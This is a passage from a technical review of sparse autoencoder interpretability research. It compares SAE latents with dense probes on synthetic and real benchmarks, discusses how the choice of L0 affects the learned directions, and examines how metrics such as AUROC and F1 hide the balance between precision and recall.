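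One of the benchmark's experiments supports this explanation. When the team made each concept's strength vary more, F1 fell for every type of SAE. They attribute the drop to weak occurrences of a concept that are hard to distinguish from interference.

The example oversimplifies by changing only the threshold, while a real SAE learns new directions at each L0. The dense probes show that directions matter. Their weights can tilt away from common sources of interference, which may be how they reach an F1 of 0.974, compared with the table's best of 0.90.

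### The same trade-off in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues had already found this pattern in a real model, in their first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Many SAEs favored precision or recall so heavily that the team used F1 as their main score.

Thresholds probably don't fully explain the trade-off in Gemma 2, because absorption also lowers recall and is more common at low L0, as is feature splitting. The synthetic data contains hierarchies, so absorption may contribute to the trade-off there too.

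Averaged over letters, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and at about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and co-authors warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 varied between letters. Rare letters such as Z scored their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50.

Rarity itself may explain part of this, because the best threshold is higher for a rarer concept. In the example above, making the concept ten times rarer raises the best threshold from about 3.3 to about 3.8.

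The best L0 also depends on how the latents are used. An L0 of 75 to 150 worked best in layers 0 to 9 for changing the model's answer from one letter to another, which is well above the range that gave the best F1 in the early layers.

### Autoencoders trained at the wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later built SynthSAEBench.

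The first experiments used smaller artificial datasets. One had 50 concepts with directions at right angles to each other, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 concepts correctly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts.

The training objective rewards this mixing for the same reason that it rewards hedging in SAEs with too few latents. In an example from their proof, concept A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, A and B occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. If the latent for A has exactly A's direction, its squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, because B is missing. The average error is 0.4. If the latent instead points along $0.6A + 0.4B$, scaled to length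 1, the errors are 0.308 and 0.077:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same pressure exists with more concepts and latents. In their simplified SAE, whenever some inputs contain more concepts than the number of latents the SAE may use per input, a small change away from the correct directions reduces the error.

The same thing happened in the dataset with 50 concepts. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at that L0 would reject the SAE with the correct directions.

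When concepts are correlated, a latent picks up a positive component of those that tend to occur with its own concept and a negative component of those that tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain some "negative Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely appear together.

Latents at a low L0 can mix concepts and still have high precision, because precision depends only on when a latent is active. In the example with A and B, the mixed latent is active on every input that contains A and on no others, so its precision and recall for A are both 1, although its decoder direction is wrong. In Chanin's test, shuffling the decoder left probe accuracy almost unchanged, which shows the same insensitivity to decoder errors. With more concepts, the mixing could also make a latent respond to the wrong inputs, but a high threshold would remove many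 of these weaker responses.

Starting training with too low an L0 can leave an SAE with incorrect latents even after L0 is raised. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11 learned the correct concepts, while one whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

### Using sparse probing to find a better L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that requires no labels. If many latents contain a component of the same concept, their decoder directions become more alike. The measure is the average similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ latents, ignoring the sign:

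$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. The language models needed an independent check, which sparse probing provided. This check measured the F1 of k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks, using SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both models, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply as L0 falls.

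Most of the publicly available SAEs checked had an L0 below 100. If the analysis is right, many published latents are mixtures, and some disappointing results with SAEs may come from a poor choice of L0.

The evidence for a target L0 of 200 is weaker than the evidence that a very low L0 is harmful. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and its minimum was not at the L0 with the best probing score. The authors recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent in an SAE. At an L0 of 750, some latents in layer 12 appeared to be active too often and others too rarely.

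The peak near an L0 of 200 is also well above the 25 to 50 at which first-letter latents had their best F1 in the early layers of the same model. The SAEs, tasks and classifiers all differed. The first-letter scores are for single latents, while each layer 12 probe combined 16. A probe fitted on several latents is less affected by false positives from any one of them, so choosing an L0 by the F1 of single latents may give a worse SAE for such probes.

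A smaller SAE should have a lower L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50 concepts, the best results came at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of the concepts that had no latent of their own.

### What artificial data can establish

SynthSAEBench is most useful as a minimum test. Its data satisfies the assumption SAEs rely on, so an SAE that fails here has little chance of recovering concepts from a language model, where the assumption may also be false. Because SAEs fail even on this data, poor scores on language models don't necessarily mean that the models represent concepts in some other way. The models may still do so, since a false assumption and the SAE's own failings could both lower its scores.

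Synthetic data also lets researchers vary the overlap between concepts, which they can't do with a language model. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction on the benchmark but poor F1 scores. Increasing this overlap improved their reconstruction further but lowered their F1. These SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps to reproduce the activations without finding the concepts behind them. Researchers would have missed this failure on a language model, where they could measure reconstruction but not F1 against the true concepts.

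Chanin used the benchmark to test other measures of SAE quality, including those in SAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs and added an artificial one that gives exactly the correct answer for 4,096 concepts. A good measure should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as the true answers do. He concludes that researchers should stop using two SAEBench measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, which remove selected latents and record the effect on other classifiers. Both also failed some of his tests that did not use artificial data.

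The benchmark can't show how large these problems are in a real model. Its designers had to guess the number of concepts, their correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and they acknowledge that language models may have properties nobody has thought to include. Some concepts may not be single directions. The same type of SAE did best when the team varied several settings, so the comparison between types is more credible than any particular score.

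Even that ranking may depend on how researchers train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same artificial data with its own training settings and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. With 100 active latents, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.825 and a Matryoshka SAE only 0.375, although Matryoshka SAEs had matched the true directions best in the original tests. All four SAE types in this comparison scored higher with 100 active latents than with 20, even though 20 is closer to the true L0 of 34. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE learns the best directions when its L0 matches the data's.

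*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a higher F1 than the benchmark's earlier best of 0.88. A researcher asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve the SAE and left it to work overnight. F1 rose to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional human input, which matches the dense probes. The original SAEs' low scores were therefore not an inevitable result of using one latent per concept. But a commenter on the post suspected that many of the gains came from tuning to this dataset, and planned to test the new SAEs on versions with different correlations and frequencies.

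## Sparse probes against dense probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE probes do better than dense probes when labels are scarce or unreliable, and found no consistent advantage across 113 yes-or-no tasks. SAE probes might do better in those conditions because, if an SAE already has a latent for a concept, a sparse probe only has to find it, while a dense probe has to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions. On the artificial data, dense probes identified concepts more accurately than the benchmark's original SAE latents did, but they learned from perfect labels and plenty of examples, which real tasks often lack.

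### The tasks and the competing probes

Thirty of the tasks came from Gurnee and colleagues. Nine of these were about people, such as whether someone is an athlete, and 21 were about two-word phrases. Other tasks asked whether a message is spam, whether a headline appeared on the front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The probes used only the activations on the last token, so they could succeed only if the model had carried the relevant information there. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average and at least 100 each.

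The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference. Scores rose with k on almost every task, so the most accurate SAE probes were not very sparse.

The SAE probes competed with five methods that used the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
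- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- small neural networks with one to three hidden layers.

Logistic regression, a dense linear probe, had the best test score more often than any other baseline.

### Choosing a method without the test data

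Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score inflates the result, just as picking the best layer does. If the test scores of ten equally good probes vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score will be about 0.03 too high on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a person who has to choose before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines, $B$, and once with the SAE probes, $S$, added. If $p^*$ is the chosen method, the benefit of having SAE probes is

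$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B}\big)$$

The benefit is negative if an SAE probe wins on the validation data by luck and then does worse on the test set. Adding several SAE probes at once makes such lucky wins more likely, and the team acknowledges that this disadvantages SAEs. But SAE probes also lost when the team compared the best one directly with the best baseline.

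The team did use test scores for two earlier choices. They picked the SAEs and values of k that did best on average across the tasks, which slightly favours the SAE probes, and they picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may slightly favour the baselines.

### Results in each condition

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC fell slightly |
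| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against a 128-latent probe | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
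| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression usually generalised better |

The team plotted the average differences for scarce data, imbalance and noise with 95% confidence intervals, and found no average improvement from SAE probes in any of the three settings. SAE probes did better on some individual tasks. The results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, although the team did not repeat the distribution-shift test on that model.

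SAE probes were the chosen method on up to 40 tasks in some settings, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because many methods had a perfect validation score when there were very few training examples, and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE probe.

In the noisy-label tests, the validation labels were noisy too, so the team could not reliably use them to choose the best method and compared two fixed methods instead. When 50% of the labels are flipped, they carry no information, so no method can learn from them.

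The scarce-data test reduced positives and negatives together. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied a case that may be more common in monitoring, with one to ten positives and many negatives. Their sparse probes used 1,024 latents, too many to inspect by hand. Using 340 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes for dishonest answers by an average of 0.055. Those five were chosen from several probe types, so the gain does not show that SAE probes are better than dense ones.

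GPT-4o mini also wrote extra spam messages based on the few real ones. SAE probes kept improving when these synthetic examples brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones. Probes that compare a text's activations with the positive and negative averages got much worse, perhaps because the synthetic messages were too alike and shifted the positive average. A penalty that lets a probe ignore most latents may partly protect it from repetitive data, but the experiment did not test the penalty's effect separately.

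### A living-room latent that misses French

The team could explain the failure best in the case of distribution shift. They altered the test texts for eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. In a test that translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. It apparently represents something narrower than the meaning of "living room", which scores on English text alone could not have shown.

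The team also tested whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. They took the eight best latents for three of the tasks, had a language model describe each one, and asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a text answers a question. Removing latents did not help with recognising politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses.

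The descriptions were also an imperfect guide. The latent that o1 ranked last, for laboratory equipment, had an AUROC of 0.648 on the French texts, compared with 0.640 for the living-room latent. With 300 test examples, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, but the living-room latent had kept little of its advantage.

### An advantage that depended on the baseline

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better than dense probes at detecting text about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues could not test that dataset, but they found a difference in method that might explain the result.

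Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest activation across all the tokens in a text. This makes sense for a latent, since it shows whether the latent's concept occurred at all. For the dense probe, they likewise took the highest value of each entry of the activation vector. Individual entries in the residual stream usually have no meaning, so their maxima are much less informative. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that dense probes trained on these maxima do poorly.

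They then built a stronger dense baseline that learns which tokens to use. If $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, its score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot a_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ measures the evidence for the concept at that token. Training learns both.

On a random sample of tasks, 128-latent SAE probes that used only the last token beat the dense last-token baseline 2.2% of the time. Taking maxima over all tokens raised the SAE win rate to 19.6%, but this comparison was uneven because the SAE probe used the whole text while the baseline still used only the last token. When both methods could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

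These percentages come from small counts. The paper describes a sample of 60 tasks, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, much of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens, which a dense probe can also do.

Gallifant and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE probes after replacing each activation with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes got worse.

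### What a named unit can reveal

Accuracy is not the only reason to use a sparse probe, because a 1-sparse probe also points to one latent that a researcher can study. Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each task and had GPT-4o describe it from the texts that activate it. These are some of the results:

| Task | Description of the best latent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | Particular rooms, especially living rooms | 0.999 |
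| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Question about causes | Questions, particularly those starting with "Why?" | 0.947 |
| Headline from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |
| News topic (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |

The fake-news latent suggests that the probe detects stories involving conspiracies. A conspiracy is a plausible clue that a story is false, but the probe would miss false stories without one. The latent for Obama-era headlines probably has little to do with the headlines' subject matter.

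The news-topic tasks are more worrying because one latent, apparently unrelated to news, almost perfectly classified all three topics, as well as a task about whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length. A probe can therefore score highly on these tasks without detecting any topic, and all three are among the 113 tasks that researchers now use to compare SAEs.

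Examining a latent also led the team to a flaw in a task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text. The latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last tokens and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

The dense probe could have led the team to the same discovery. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, its highest scores were also on punctuation. The SAE's advantage here was convenience, because public websites already have descriptions and example texts for many latents.

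The result was more ambiguous on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585 activated on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation conflicted with CoLA's labels did look ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." When three language models classified 1,000 sentences, their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. Logistic regression on the raw activations also flagged mislabelled sentences.

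On the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This might show a real advantage of sparsity, since a 1-sparse probe can't easily learn the errors in its training labels. But the comparison includes only sentences where CoLA's labels count as wrong, so a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would score zero, and random guessing would score 50%. Since all the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy, the latent must have done somewhat worse on the other sentences.

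Not all the supposed labelling errors were clear. One of the sentences that most strongly activated the latent was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." The word order is unusual, but the sentence is grammatical. The latent may partly respond to unusual sentences in general.

The best argument for SAEs is that they find their latents without labels. Training a dense probe requires already knowing which concept to look for, but reading the latents that are active on a dataset can reveal a concept or a flaw that nobody had thought to label, as happened with the full stops. Kantamneni and colleagues add that a dense probe gives only one broad direction per task, while an SAE probe can separate several independent clues. Both benefits depend on accurate descriptions of the latents, and the description of the Italy latent was wrong.

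### From sparse probing to a benchmark

SAEBench uses sparse probing to score whole SAEs. If an SAE concentrates each concept in a few latents, a probe limited to those latents should classify well. For this purpose, an SAE probe doesn't have to beat a dense one.

The original SAEBench test uses the top 1, 2 or 5 latents. It combines each latent's activations across the tokens of a text and reports accuracy. Its five datasets cover languages, professions and topics.

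SAEBench later added the sae-probes version, a standard way to compare SAEs. It comes from a study in which Kantamneni and colleagues doubted the usefulness of SAEs. This version reports AUROC and F1 as well as accuracy.

Chanin ran both versions five times on four published SAEs. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs:

| SAE | Original, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 1 | Original, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
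|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.852 ± 0.003 | 0.800 ± 0.002 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.806 ± 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.690 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.003 | 0.724 ± 0.001 |
| Llama Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.782 ± 0.003 | 0.742 ± 0.003 | 0.869 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.003 |

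The sae-probes version was usually more stable than the original test, but for Llama Scope at k = 1 the two were equally noisy. The two tests also ranked the SAEs differently. At k = 1, the smaller Gemma Scope SAE scored 3.4 points higher than the larger one on the original test, but they scored the same on sae-probes. Llama Scope scored 6 points higher than the larger Gemma Scope SAE on the original test and 2 points lower on sae-probes. The noise between runs is far too small to explain this reversal, so the choice of tasks and probing method must matter.

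An SAE's score can change when the test is rerun, and also when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. On the original test at k = 1, a different variant scored highest in each round of training. The sae-probes version detected a small but real difference between variants at k = 1 and k = 5, but at k = 16 it too had a different winner in each round.

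Even the ranking of SAEs within one test can depend on k. In the original test, the rankings of the same Matryoshka variants at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, so variants that did well with one latent tended to do worse with ten. SAEs that differed more were easier to tell apart, and sae-probes distinguished them well.

Chanin's test on artificial data also indicates what sparse probing measures. He ranked the 35 trained SAEs and a few control SAEs by their probing accuracy on single concepts, and compared this ranking with two others based on the true answers:

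| Compared with | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well latent directions match the true ones | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| How accurately latents fire (F1) | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |

The values are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Sparse probing measures the quality of the directions much better than it measures how accurately the latents fire. Chanin attributes this to the probe learning its own threshold. If a latent is weakly active on thousands of unrelated texts, the probe can learn a threshold above those activations. Someone who treats every activation above zero as a sign of the concept would still get all those false positives.

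The scores also stop being useful for comparing SAEs once they approach the maximum. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on the single-concept tasks, but the average similarity of an SAE's directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Newer SAEs on the same tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types had slightly better probing scores in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

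In July 2026, Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve probing more directly. Ordinary SAE training minimises the reconstruction error, but two reconstructions with the same error can preserve different information. Deshpande added a term that penalises changes in what linear probes predict. For a batch of $n$ activation vectors, collected in a matrix $X$, the operator

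$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$$

turns any set of labels into the predictions of the best linear probe for those labels. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If $\hat X$ is the SAE's reconstruction, the added term measures the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat X}$, relative to the size of $K_X$.

On GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion in linear predictions by about 11% in each of three training runs, without worsening reconstruction. Deshpande then trained one SAE with the extra term and one without it on Pythia 160M and tested both on the 113 tasks. The two SAEs had almost the same reconstruction error and L0. With five latents, the SAE with the extra term had an AUROC 0.0039 lower than the other (95% confidence interval 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower).

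That difference is tiny and might reverse with another pair of SAEs. But it is no evidence that preserving more information for dense probes also concentrates concepts in fewer latents. When Deshpande trained dense probes on the full reconstructions or on all the latents, the two SAEs performed almost equally.

Deshpande also grouped the 113 tasks into 60 families of related concepts and gave each family equal weight. Three tasks are about boroughs of New York, for instance, and 21 are about two-word phrases. An SAE with good latents for phrases could win many tasks through that one strength, so the equal weighting is a sensible precaution.

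Vafaii, Rao and colleagues report better results in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (October 2026). Their method, BeFOND, replaces the SAE's encoder with a calculation that repeatedly adjusts all the latents together. An ordinary encoder computes each latent directly from the input, so two latents with overlapping directions may both activate when only one concept is present. In BeFOND, a latent that accounts for part of the input reduces the evidence for competing latents.

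On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND had better single-latent probing scores than all the SAEs it was compared with. Its scores kept rising as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the SAEs' scores mostly levelled off. At the largest size, it matched Gemma Scope after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas Gemma Scope was trained on 8 billion.

If the result holds up, a single latent can identify concepts more reliably than earlier benchmarks suggested. But the result compares BeFOND with other SAEs, so it does not show that one BeFOND latent can match a dense probe. On artificial data, BeFOND also found rare concepts with few misses and few false positives. The low number of false positives is consistent with competition between latents reducing interference.

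### Neurons or latents

SAEs became popular partly because researchers thought individual neurons were too polysemantic to interpret. Arora and colleagues challenged part of this view at ICML 2026. They reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on similarly small sets of either.

Their evidence comes from circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a behaviour, such as verb agreement. They found the verb agreement circuit by using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer, and about 100 neurons were enough. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out separate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

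This does not show that neurons and latents are equally good units to probe. A circuit can be small even if each of its neurons also responds to unrelated text, because the method only identifies which neurons matter for the task at hand. The phrase neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied also responded to unrelated text, while their transcoder latents responded to it much less.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not include neurons in their comparison, because both their SAEs and dense probes used the residual stream. They mention a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographical facts better than SAE latents did. Running k-sparse probes on MLP neurons and on SAE latents from the same layer, with the same 113 tasks, would compare the two more directly. Whatever the result, neurons have the practical advantage of requiring no training beyond the model's own.

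### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these benchmarks reports precision and recall separately. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUROC, as did Deshpande, and the original SAEBench test uses accuracy. The sae-probes version adds F1, which combines precision and recall. Tyagi and Heimersheim reported recall at a false positive rate of 1%, but not precision.

We therefore can't tell from the averages why dense probes did better. Low recall would suggest narrow or absorbed latents, while low precision would suggest broad or polysemantic ones, and these problems have different remedies.

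The living-room latent illustrates how much AUROC can conceal. For a latent that is either on or off, with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.64 then means only that recall is 0.28 higher than the false positive rate. The latent could fire on 28% of the French phrases and none of the negatives, or on 78% of the French phrases and half of the negatives.

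The class-imbalance results have a similar gap, because they do not show how many false positives a probe would produce when the concept is rare. The test set had the same share of positives as the training set, but AUROC does not depend on that share. The results therefore show only how imbalanced training data affects a probe's ranking of examples.

For sae-probes, the missing numbers are recoverable for each task. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the test set and $e$ is the share of errors (1 minus accuracy), then the share of true positives among all examples is

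$$t = \frac{F_1\, e}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

Recall is $t/\pi$. The false negatives are $\pi - t$ and the remaining errors are false positives, so precision is $t/(2t + e - \pi)$. This works whenever the probe makes at least one error and the two scores use the same threshold. Here are three probes with an accuracy of 0.80 on a test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives:

| F1 | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
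|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.800 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.833 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The original SAEBench test would give all three probes the same score. Adding F1 distinguishes them only on individual tasks, because many different mixtures of high-precision and high-recall probes could produce the same average accuracy and F1 over 113 tasks.

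The best method can also depend on the score used. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on emails and tested them on text messages, using many extra negative examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.012 but lowered their recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would therefore choose probes that miss more spam at that false positive rate.
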